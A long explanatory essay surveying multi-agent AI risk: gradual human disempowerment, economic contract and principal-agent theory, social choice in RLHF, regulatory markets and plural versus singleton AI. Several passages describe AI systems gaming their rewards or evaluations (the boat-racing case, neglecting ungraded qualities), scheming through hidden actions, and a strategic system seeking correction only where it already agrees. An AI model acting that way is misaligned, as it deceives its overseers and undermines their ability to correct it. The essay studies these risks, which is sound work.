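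Critch answered by describing how a board stops overseeing its automated chief executive. At first, the chief executive meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. All the boards wish the others would stop doing this, but they fail to make a deal, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

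Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree, because small imperfections add up. Suppose each decision has a 99.99% chance of being what the principal wants, and errors are independent. The chance that a million decisions are all correct is 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4 in 10^44. This matters only if the errors do lasting damage and nobody corrects them, but the board has given up the meetings where it might have corrected them.

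Christiano thought such a system was plainly misaligned, even if the directors had told it to hurry. If it keeps them happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really want, it is doing what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

So part of the disagreement is about what to call the problem. Another participant suggested a more useful test: how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, and most of the damage comes from competition so intense that developers can't spare even those two days. If correcting the system takes a large fraction of the effort spent training it, alignment is the main problem.

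### Would the ruthless win?

The other part of the disagreement is about how much caring about people puts an organisation at a competitive disadvantage. Critch feared that organisations that used their resources only to acquire more would outcompete those that also wanted, say, people to have good relationships with their children.

Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He estimated that if you saved 95% of your income in an economy where the average was 99%, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. You would still be 5,000 times as rich as before. The loss is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, since 10,000 to the power of 95/99 is about 6,900. Keeping everyone alive and comfortable would take only a small part of such wealth. Christiano was more worried about war and insecure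 property rights, which can take away wealth much faster than a lower savings rate can reduce your share of it.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. In his scenario, two cultures both want to preserve human values. Within the first, a subculture starts to put efficiency first, and its AI serves it faithfully. Each step is too small to make the leaders of the two cultures negotiate. The first culture pulls ahead, so the second lets a similar subculture grow. Eventually the two subcultures work together better than the wider cultures do, and overwhelm them.

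Christiano asked for an example of that last step. He argued that an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese competitors would lose business, and asked why the two countries' industries would cooperate better than the countries themselves. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and planned to address the confusion in another post. Christiano's argument is stronger, because a deal that makes two companies richer does not explain why they would stop serving the people who own them.

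Shulman added that governments would step in, since the leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. Only a handful of governments would have to agree to slow down, and they could sacrifice a lot for safety and still stay ahead of everybody else. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment of each system with its principal would remove most of the risk.

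Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. By 2024, Critch thought there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage giving this later estimate. These are personal judgements, and nobody has a method for checking them.

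Both sides made concessions. Christiano agreed that the ability to make deals matters in almost any story about extinction, and that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was willing to call the companies in the story misaligned, and admitted that the story should have been clearer about their failure to strike a bargain. He also accepted that better alignment would make it less tempting to cut corners, and was not asking Christiano to give up alignment research.

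They still disagreed about who should solve the bargaining problem. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested leaving it to the AIs. She argued that once each system is aligned with its principal, it can help design more cooperative successors, and it has a reason to do so if there is even a small chance that its rivals will do the same. The ten agents with the reservoir would look for a deal, because a binding agreement would be worth 2 to each of their principals. Critch worried that companies would give up too much control before anyone had worked out how to make such agreements.

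### How people could lose their influence

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond companies to culture and the state. They apply "alignment" to institutions as well as AI, using it to mean how far a system satisfies what people want. People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them, and AI could end that dependence. Its role is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

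Companies need workers and customers, and these are mostly the same people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. People have money to spend because their work is useful, so companies make what people want. If AI does the work, wages stop, and companies lose much of their reason to produce things for people who live on wages.

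Competition pushes companies to adopt AI, as in the production web, and Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes add to the cost of employing people, and few similar costs apply to AI. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

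The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live very well on investments or a basic income while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Christiano's patient saver would escape poverty but might still lose influence. The paper cites an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

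Culture has depended on people to hold and spread ideas. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out when their community fails, which sets a rough limit on how harmful it can be. AI could weaken this limit by creating and spreading ideas without people. A small example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

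States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Suppose taxes on people's work provide 80% of a government's revenue. A strike that stops half of that work costs the government 40% of its revenue, so it has good reason to listen to the strikers. If AI companies provide most of the revenue and taxes on work only 10%, the same strike costs it 5%. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil money and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government that relies on AI for its security no longer has to worry about such refusals.

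These institutions may fail to keep each other in check. A state can regulate its companies, but companies can also use their money to influence the state and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Fixing one problem may also make another worse. If AI takes most jobs, the obvious answer is for the state to tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the payments would last only as long as the state chose to make them. The state would also have less reason to care what citizens thought, because it would no longer rely on them for funding.

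All of this can happen without an AI seizing power or even disobeying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence while each system follows the goals it was given. Christiano's question applies here too, since an AI that really cared about its principal's interests would warn of the danger. But the warning may not help. A citizen's AI can explain why the government has stopped listening but can't make it listen, and a company's AI may correctly advise the board that the company must replace its workers to stay in business.

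### Would people notice and resist?

Even if governments can relieve poverty caused by AI, treating it as the main danger overlooks the leverage people would lose as workers and taxpayers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford to live. It places much of the risk management downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. Meeting those needs would deal with absolute disempowerment, at least while governments kept paying, but it wouldn't restore people's leverage.

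The main objection raised in 2026 is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Jedlička thinks both are too close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it, so they describe societies sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be very unusual historically.

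According to Jedlička, people respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can change what happens. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. People might organise against AI, or reject it because they felt it threatened their freedom. Others might grow attached to it and organise to defend it. Countries could also take very different paths, so the future could branch or reverse rather than decline steadily, as in the gradual scenarios.

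This is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which current trends just continue. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and revolutions. They argue that these will work less well once institutions can manage without the people who take part in them. They also expect resistance in one country to have limited effect. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their citizens in control, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose citizens have the least influence. Jedlička also doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. A major social conflict could lead to sensible limits on AI, but it could also persuade a frightened government to automate its police.

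People have the most leverage over companies and governments that still need their labour, but at that stage the economy may be booming and the loss of influence may be hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to start measuring it early. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues to support human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule makes companies give up, the more they gain by evading it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

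## The case that alignment is partly a problem for economics and the other social sciences

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, and people have worked on aligning institutions for centuries. Employers rely on workers they can't watch all day, shareholders on managers who know the business better than they do, and voters on officials who may neglect them once elected. None of these principals can spell out everything they want or see everything their agents do. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied how such arrangements fail and how to make the failures less severe, and some researchers think much of that theory applies to AI.

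Contract theory and principal–agent theory mostly deal with one principal and one agent, much as a lab's alignment programme does. Social choice and welfare economics deal with many people, so they are more useful for understanding a world with many developers.

### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A reward function assigns a value to each outcome during a system's training. The ideal contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, and if a court could enforce it, the agent's interests would match the principal's perfectly. Nobody can write such a contract. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn out to be rotten.

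Contracts have gaps because people can't think of everything, drafting more clauses costs more than it is worth, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. AI designers have similar trouble. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. People also leave some gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more. Developers similarly revise a reward after seeing how the system behaves, which is safe only if the early version can't do much damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of a perfect one.

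Incomplete contracts still work reasonably well between people. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot whose reward function has the same terms knocks it over. The worker acts differently because courts and customs add implied terms to the contract. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel guilty.

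Programming in a rule about vases wouldn't be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case the vase wouldn't matter. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out how the surrounding community would judge such cases, as a human worker can. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on these outside norms.

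This looks easier now than in 2018, because a language model has read enough to know that people don't want their vases broken. But a human worker also has something to lose, while a model may know the norm and have nothing at stake. A second difficulty arises when the principals are rivals. Courts and customs fill gaps in a contract well if both sides accept them, but two hostile states may not share a court or many customs. An agent working across their border could find two conflicting sets of implied terms.

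Economists also remedy gaps by giving the agent the whole result of its work, as when an owner sells the firm to its manager. For an AI that tags photographs on a social network, this might mean rewarding it for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for accurate tags. Google's software once tagged Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all of these measures, so a broader reward would have penalized the mistake. But that reward would align the tagger with Google's interests, which leave out any harm to others that doesn't also hurt the company.

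### Speed and care

Principal–agent theory starts from what the principal doesn't know about the agent. Economists call this moral hazard when the principal can't see the agent's actions, and adverse selection when the agent knows something about itself that the principal doesn't.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates moral hazard with a gold mine. The owner can't see whether the miner works hard, but can see whether the mine yields $2,000 or $500 worth of gold. Hard work raises the chance of the larger yield from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the owner's expected return before wages is $1,000. If the owner promises $100 for the larger yield, the miner works hard and the expected profit rises to about $1,433.

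Bonuses can do harm once a job has more than one part. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed this for an agent who divides effort between something the principal can measure and something the principal can't. Let s be the hours an agent spends on speed, which the principal can measure, and c the hours spent on care, which the principal can't. The two are perfect substitutes in cost, meaning that an hour of one is exactly as tiring as an hour of the other, so the agent's cost depends only on the total. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people like some work, so the cost is lowest at a positive number of hours. If that number is 8, the cost could be

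C = (s + c − 8)² / 2

Suppose the job is worth s × c to the principal, so that fast work without any care is worthless. On a fixed wage, the agent works 8 hours, doesn't mind how they are divided, and is happy to spend 4 on speed and 4 on care if asked. The job is then worth 16.

Now the principal adds a bonus of 2 for each hour of speed, so the agent maximises

2s − (s + c − 8)² / 2

Moving an hour from care to speed earns the agent 2 more for no extra work, so c falls to zero. The agent then adds hours of speed until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens at s = 10. The agent now works two hours more than before, and the job is worth 10 × 0 = 0. With a bonus of only 0.01, the agent works 8.01 hours and still spends all of them on speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the principal can measure speed perfectly and the agent doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom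 used this to explain why home repair contracts rarely reward timely completion, even though delays are common and very disruptive. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which they can't easily write into a bonus.

Most tasks are less extreme. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and complements if it makes it less costly. When the agent would put some effort into both tasks, and risk doesn't matter, the best bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model comes to

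bonus = value of one more unit of speed − value of the care it displaces

If speed and care are each worth 1 per unit and a unit of speed displaces half a unit of care, the bonus for speed should be 0.5 per unit. If the two are complements, and a unit of speed brings half a unit of extra care with it, the bonus should be 1.5. A developer therefore needs to know which case it is in before rewarding what it can measure. Training a coding model to pass tests might make it more careful in general, or might teach it to write code that passes the tests and does little else.

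Other remedies follow from the same economic model. Employers can forbid distracting activities, or they can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. A developer could similarly use one AI model to write code quickly and another, trained without a reward for speed, to review it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI in general. They assume that a task has more qualities than any evaluation can cover, and that training makes the AI respond partly to its evaluators and partly to what its principal wants. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one is graded, and evaluation accounts for 80% of the AI's motivation. The AI then acts as if the ungraded quality were worth a fifth as much as the graded one. If quality rises with the square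 root of effort, the AI puts 25 times as much effort into the graded quality. Wang and Huang prove that such an AI will tend to neglect whatever its evaluators don't cover, regardless of the training method.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents get more tools, because the tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way, evaluators have at least 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and at least 5,050 with 100. Five checks per tool would cover about 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The proof shows which way effort will shift but not how much this matters. Many of the 5,050 qualities may be trivial, and some will improve along with the graded ones, as they acknowledge.

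Labs face the multitask problem too. Investors can see revenue, release dates and benchmark scores much more easily than they can see how carefully a lab tested its model. Stronger rewards for what they can see may draw effort away from safety, even at a lab that wants to be careful.

Hidden effort also causes trouble in teams. Suppose four agents share the proceeds of a project equally, and an extra hour of work from any of them adds 100 to the total but costs that agent 40. The hour is worthwhile for the team, but the agent who works it receives only 25, so nobody works it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains Bengt Holmström's 1982 result that if a team must divide exactly what it earns and nobody can see individual effort, no way of sharing generally produces the right amount of work. Someone has to monitor the members, penalise them or keep part of the proceeds.

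### Whose values?

Developers often say they want to align AI with human values, but people's values conflict. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C to a question. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever answer the AI gives, a majority would have preferred a different one.

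Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its most famous result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions that seem reasonable for any such method, and an older version of the entry includes the requirement of a consistent ranking:

- It gives a ranking of the options, never a cycle.
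- It can handle any coherent set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's choice between A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings satisfies all five conditions. Groups can still make sensible decisions, as they do in elections that break one condition or another, but there is no neutral way to add up "human values". Somebody has to choose the method, and different methods favour different people.

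AI developers have already made this choice, mostly without discussing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The standard version gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), scores fitted to people's preferences between answers rank those answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, if the developer has unlimited data and puts no restrictions on the scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The two rankings agree because the best-fitting scores make each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual one.

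The Borda count breaks the last of Arrow's conditions. Suppose three people prefer a frank answer, A, to a cautious one, B, and two people prefer B. If an answer gets one point each time a person ranks it above another answer, A wins by 3 points to 2. If we add B2, a slightly clumsier rewording of B that everyone ranks just below it, three people have the order A, B, B2 and two have B, B2, A. A now gets 6 points and B gets 7, so the cautious answer wins although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. How often a model rephrases an answer can therefore affect how its makers rank it.

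Many developers first replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats. A, the frank answer, beats both B and B2, so this seemingly minor step in preparing the data is enough to make the majority's preferred answer win again.

One merit of the Borda count is that it favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over those that please a narrow majority and annoy the rest, although critics say this makes for bland answers. Other methods don't give each answer a single score. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects this method to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the example with the cycle, Nash learning would give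 each answer a third of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that a single set of model parameters can match the expected effect of letting a randomly chosen person decide.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalisation as another option. If each user has a model trained to their own taste, users don't need to agree on a shared model. This works well for tone and style but much less well when one user's request affects other people. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents jointly delivering medical aid after an earthquake. One works for a charity that wants to help whoever needs it most, two work for governments that want their own citizens treated first, and one works for a logistics company that wants to keep costs down.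 Even if each agent is loyal to its principal, they still have to decide together who gets the medicine.

Each lab chooses its own raters and its own way of combining their views, so two labs could each align a model with "human values" and get models that disagree. Better social choice methods inside each lab wouldn't remove that disagreement, because nobody has chosen a method for combining views across labs.

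### What markets can and can't align

Markets are one way for people with different values to get along without agreeing on a common ranking. By the first welfare theorem, if markets are complete and perfectly competitive, voluntary trade leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, where nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this as a kind of alignment, because selfish decisions then add up to an efficient result for the group.

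AI markets fall short of each condition:

| What the theorem requires | How AI markets fall short |
|---|---|
| **Complete markets:** people can make every possible trade, including trades over effects on third parties | A person at risk from a distant lab's model can't pay the lab to be more careful or charge it for the danger |
| **No transaction costs** | Billions of people bear the risk, and they can't all bargain with the developers |
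| **Shared information** | A developer knows more about its model's faults than customers, rivals or governments do |
| **No market power** | Training the most capable models is so expensive that only a few companies can do it |

Missing information can harm a market even when buyers and sellers trade willingly. Rauba and colleagues give the standard example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls. If customers can't tell a carefully tested model from a hastily released one, they won't pay extra for the testing, and the careful developer loses money on it.

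Even a market that met all the conditions could have terrible results for some people. In a market, people's wishes count only in proportion to what they have to trade. Someone whose labour has lost its value because of AI has little to trade, and may go hungry even if the market is efficient. By the second welfare theorem, society can reach any efficient distribution by first redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. That requires a government able and willing to redistribute, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken governments' reasons to do so.

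When markets fail, the usual remedy is regulation, but regulators have to keep up with the companies. In its 2017 fiscal year, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, which Critch cited with approval, propose using markets to regulate the market:

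1. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for commercial drones.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits.
3. It requires every AI developer to hire one of them.
4. The regulators devise their own methods and compete for customers, and lose their licences if they don't achieve the outcomes.

This differs from self-regulation because the government chooses the goals and can punish a regulator that misses them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds that private regulators all have to meet the government's standard, so they compete on cost and convenience rather than on how well they protect the public. This competition is meant to lead some of them to invent cheaper and better ways to test AI, as companies in other markets invent better products.

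The main danger is that regulators will be lenient with the companies that pay them. Clark and Hadfield cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings, and medical devices and British legal services as more hopeful cases. The multitask result applies here because a regulator's licence can depend only on what the government can measure. The government can count drone accidents but not catastrophes that haven't happened yet, so a regulator could meet every target while neglecting the risk that matters most.

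The proposal also needs an authority that can enforce it. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theoretic study of regulatory markets, assumes one government strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator. That is plausible within one country, but Clark and Hadfield want regulatory markets to be global. Governments would first have to agree on the outcomes and on who grants the licences.

### Can the theory handle agents that outsmart their principals?

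Economic models usually assume that the agent cares about penalties and that the principal knows what the agent could do. A very capable AI might violate both assumptions.

The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless found the theory reassuring. Christiano feared that AI systems would gradually gain influence until people lost control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse*, Hanson told him that this didn't fit the large literature on agency failures. *And the AI would have got away with it too if* replies that human agents do betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore works only if courts, police or rivals can still catch and punish a powerful AI.

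Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, searched the literature and consulted contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the agent was more rational than the principal. Results also often depended on small details, so a finding about salespeople may not apply to AI systems. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example in which someone asks a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. The machine succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. A model in which the principal knows about this reaction from the start can't be used to estimate how likely such a surprise is.

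The literature doesn't refute Christiano either. Economists measure agency failures by the agent's rent, the amount it gets beyond the minimum needed to make it do the job. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needed only ordinary rents. In that scenario, the harm comes later, when AI systems use the wealth and influence they have built up. The literature's models don't cover what agents do with their earnings.

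Hanson answered that people could make the same complaint about any economic theory, since every theory simplifies. He argued that economists can model surprises of this kind if they are common in ordinary life, and that those who think AI is radically different should show why. Carlier and Davidson thought new models could help estimate the size of AI systems' rents. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring should raise rents, while competition should lower them, because companies can copy an AI far more easily than they can train another worker.

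Some of the assumptions are also less of a problem than they look. AI systems don't work for wages, but they need computing power, which can take the place of wages in an economic model. In the discussion of Carlier and Davidson's essay, one commenter argued that legal enforcement was irrelevant because the "contract" with an AI is the motivation its developer trains into it, and the AI will act on that motivation without a court. But the AI will act on the motivation that training actually produced, which may differ from the one the developer wanted. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an incentive has no effect on an AI agent unless it enters the agent's decisions, however carefully people describe it. For example, telling a model that it will lose computing power for cheating won't deter it unless its training made that loss a factor in its decisions.

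Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already distinguished weakly strategic systems, whose rewards simply differ from what people want, from strongly strategic ones, which might manipulate people or rewrite their own rewards. They were more confident about applying economics to weakly strategic systems. For strongly strategic ones, they suggested borrowing from signalling theory. Employers can use a degree as a sign of ability if getting one is much harder for less able people. Similarly, a misaligned AI loses more from human correction than an aligned one does, so an AI's willingness to ask for correction might be a sign of alignment. They acknowledged that a clever system could ask for correction only where it already agreed with people.

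Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, is a familiar combination of hidden actions and hidden information. A supervising AI can't see everything its subordinates have read, can't understand their internal parameters, and may never see the reasoning behind their reports. Economists would recommend closer monitoring for the hidden actions and better screening for the hidden goals. Those are sensible places to start, but economists have usually designed screens for people. A screen is useless against an agent that can figure out what a well-behaved agent would do.

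Wang and Huang try to extend the theory to this case. They conjecture that above some level of ability, an AI gains more from making its work hard to evaluate than from doing the work better. Beyond that point, a more capable AI could leave its principal worse off. They give only a partial argument, and nobody has yet shown where the threshold would be, if there is one.

The objection has much less force when the agents are companies and governments. A lab's executives respond to fines, licences and revenue whether or not its models do, and they are no smarter than the people who regulate them. Economics can therefore help with competition between developers even if it is of little help with a superintelligence. It helps less if the executives hand their decisions to AI systems, as the boards do in Critch's story.

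### How far the fields have come together

In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, published the essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wanted social scientists mainly to run experiments on people. Many alignment methods depend on human judgement, and people are biased and inconsistent, so they proposed testing some methods with humans in place of machines. In one example, two people debate a question and a third judges who is right. Irving and Askell were less concerned with markets or rivalry between developers.

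Social choice has probably spread furthest since then. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) found little work connecting the field to the alignment of modern AI. Two years later, there was enough for a survey by Halpern and colleagues, who work at Google Research and two universities. These results may have caught on because a lab can apply them to its own training data without anyone else's agreement.

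The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving later became chief scientist, launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project in 2025. It invites proposals from economic theory, game theory and cognitive science as well as machine learning.

The best count of how separate the fields are covers AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and lack of accountability. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They used a language model to judge how seriously each paper engaged with the other field, and checked some of its judgements themselves. They found no real engagement in 95.4% of the papers. Sixty per cent of the safety papers never mentioned AI ethics, and 75% of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety. Of the other 163 papers, 32 mainly attacked the other field,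 72 discussed both fields without connecting them, and 59 tried to build on both.

Only six of the 163 papers dealt with the idea that AI systems can be safe individually and unsafe together, making it the rarest of the 15 themes that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified. The collection leaves out safety papers that study groups of AI systems without engaging with ethics, and it has no separate sample of economics, so it can't show how much economists contribute. Still, the count suggests that researchers who combine safety and ethics rarely do so to study collective safety. They more often discuss whose values AI should follow, which was also the main subject when safety and ethics researchers met at a Stanford workshop. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, Hadfield-Menell argued there that the formal argument for worrying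 about flawed rewards is also an argument for giving more people a say in how developers build AI.

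## The case that many competing AIs are safer than one

The most direct way to give more people a say over AI is to let them have powerful AI of their own. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction author, argues that control by a few is more dangerous than wide access, though many safety researchers would prefer a few models under tight control. He compares two visions of a safe future. In the "singleton" vision, the most trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the "plural" vision, almost everyone has access to powerful AIs, and safety comes from the checks they place on each other.

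Naam expects accidents and malicious use in a world with many competing AIs, as happened with the printing press and the internet. But he thinks such a world would avoid the concentration of power behind some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He puts the burden of proof on those who would make an exception for AI, because the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history.

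That history is less decisive than it sounds because it involves people of roughly equal ability sharing power. Nobody has yet tried sharing power with machines far more capable than people. The same century also produced nuclear weapons, which governments have mostly tried to keep from spreading.

### Against a single superintelligence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sided with Naam in an October 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. Altman would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion, as Parekh (2026) quotes him in *AI: OpenAI's ‘Trillion AIs’ Future*. He thinks society is robust because many people keep each other in check and work together. He used to worry that AI was heading towards one centralised mind, but now finds teams of agents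 more promising. OpenAI sells such agents, and a trillion of them from one company would provide far fewer than a trillion independent checks. Altman also said that developers would eventually need real confidence that their models want people to stay in control, so he doesn't see having many AIs as a substitute for alignment.

Creating a singleton could itself be dangerous. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first developer is unlikely to be able to stop its rivals so cleanly in a slow takeoff. The developer would have to sabotage other projects by hacking them and then monitor the world for new ones, and the attempt could fail or escalate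 to nuclear war.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, object to the way developers would build such a system. Developers usually train an AI as if the world around it were fixed. In the standard mathematical description, an action a turns situation s into situation s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, a)

and this probability doesn't depend on the AI's overall strategy. Once other people and AIs start to react to that strategy, it does. Suppose a booking agent learns that reserving tables at two restaurants and cancelling one gets its user a better evening. When rival agents do the same, restaurants overbook to make up for the empty tables, and the trick stops working. The more aggressively a system exploits past patterns, the faster others change them. More intelligence can make this worse, because it gives the others a stronger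 reason to adapt.

Trivedi and colleagues see cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. They want developers to test AIs against opponents that adapt, and to treat institutions as part of the design. This supports Naam's distrust of a single perfect system, since nobody can finish designing one for a world that will change in response to it. But competing AIs caused the trouble at the restaurants, so a world with many AIs would also need good rules.

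### Balance and separation of powers

Political scientists have two main accounts of how divided power protects people. According to balance-of-power theory, states with no government above them side against any state that is becoming strong enough to dominate the rest, as much of Europe did against Napoleon. They do this because they want to survive, so the balance doesn't depend on any of them being good.

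Suppose five AI powers each have 20% of the world's computing power. If one turns on the others, the other four together have four times its computing power. If one has 60%, the other four cannot match it even together, so joining forces offers the least protection when one power already has a large lead.

States also fail to balance when they could. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by the political scientist William Wohlforth and colleagues, reported eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its main rivals one after another, defeating the last in 221 BC.

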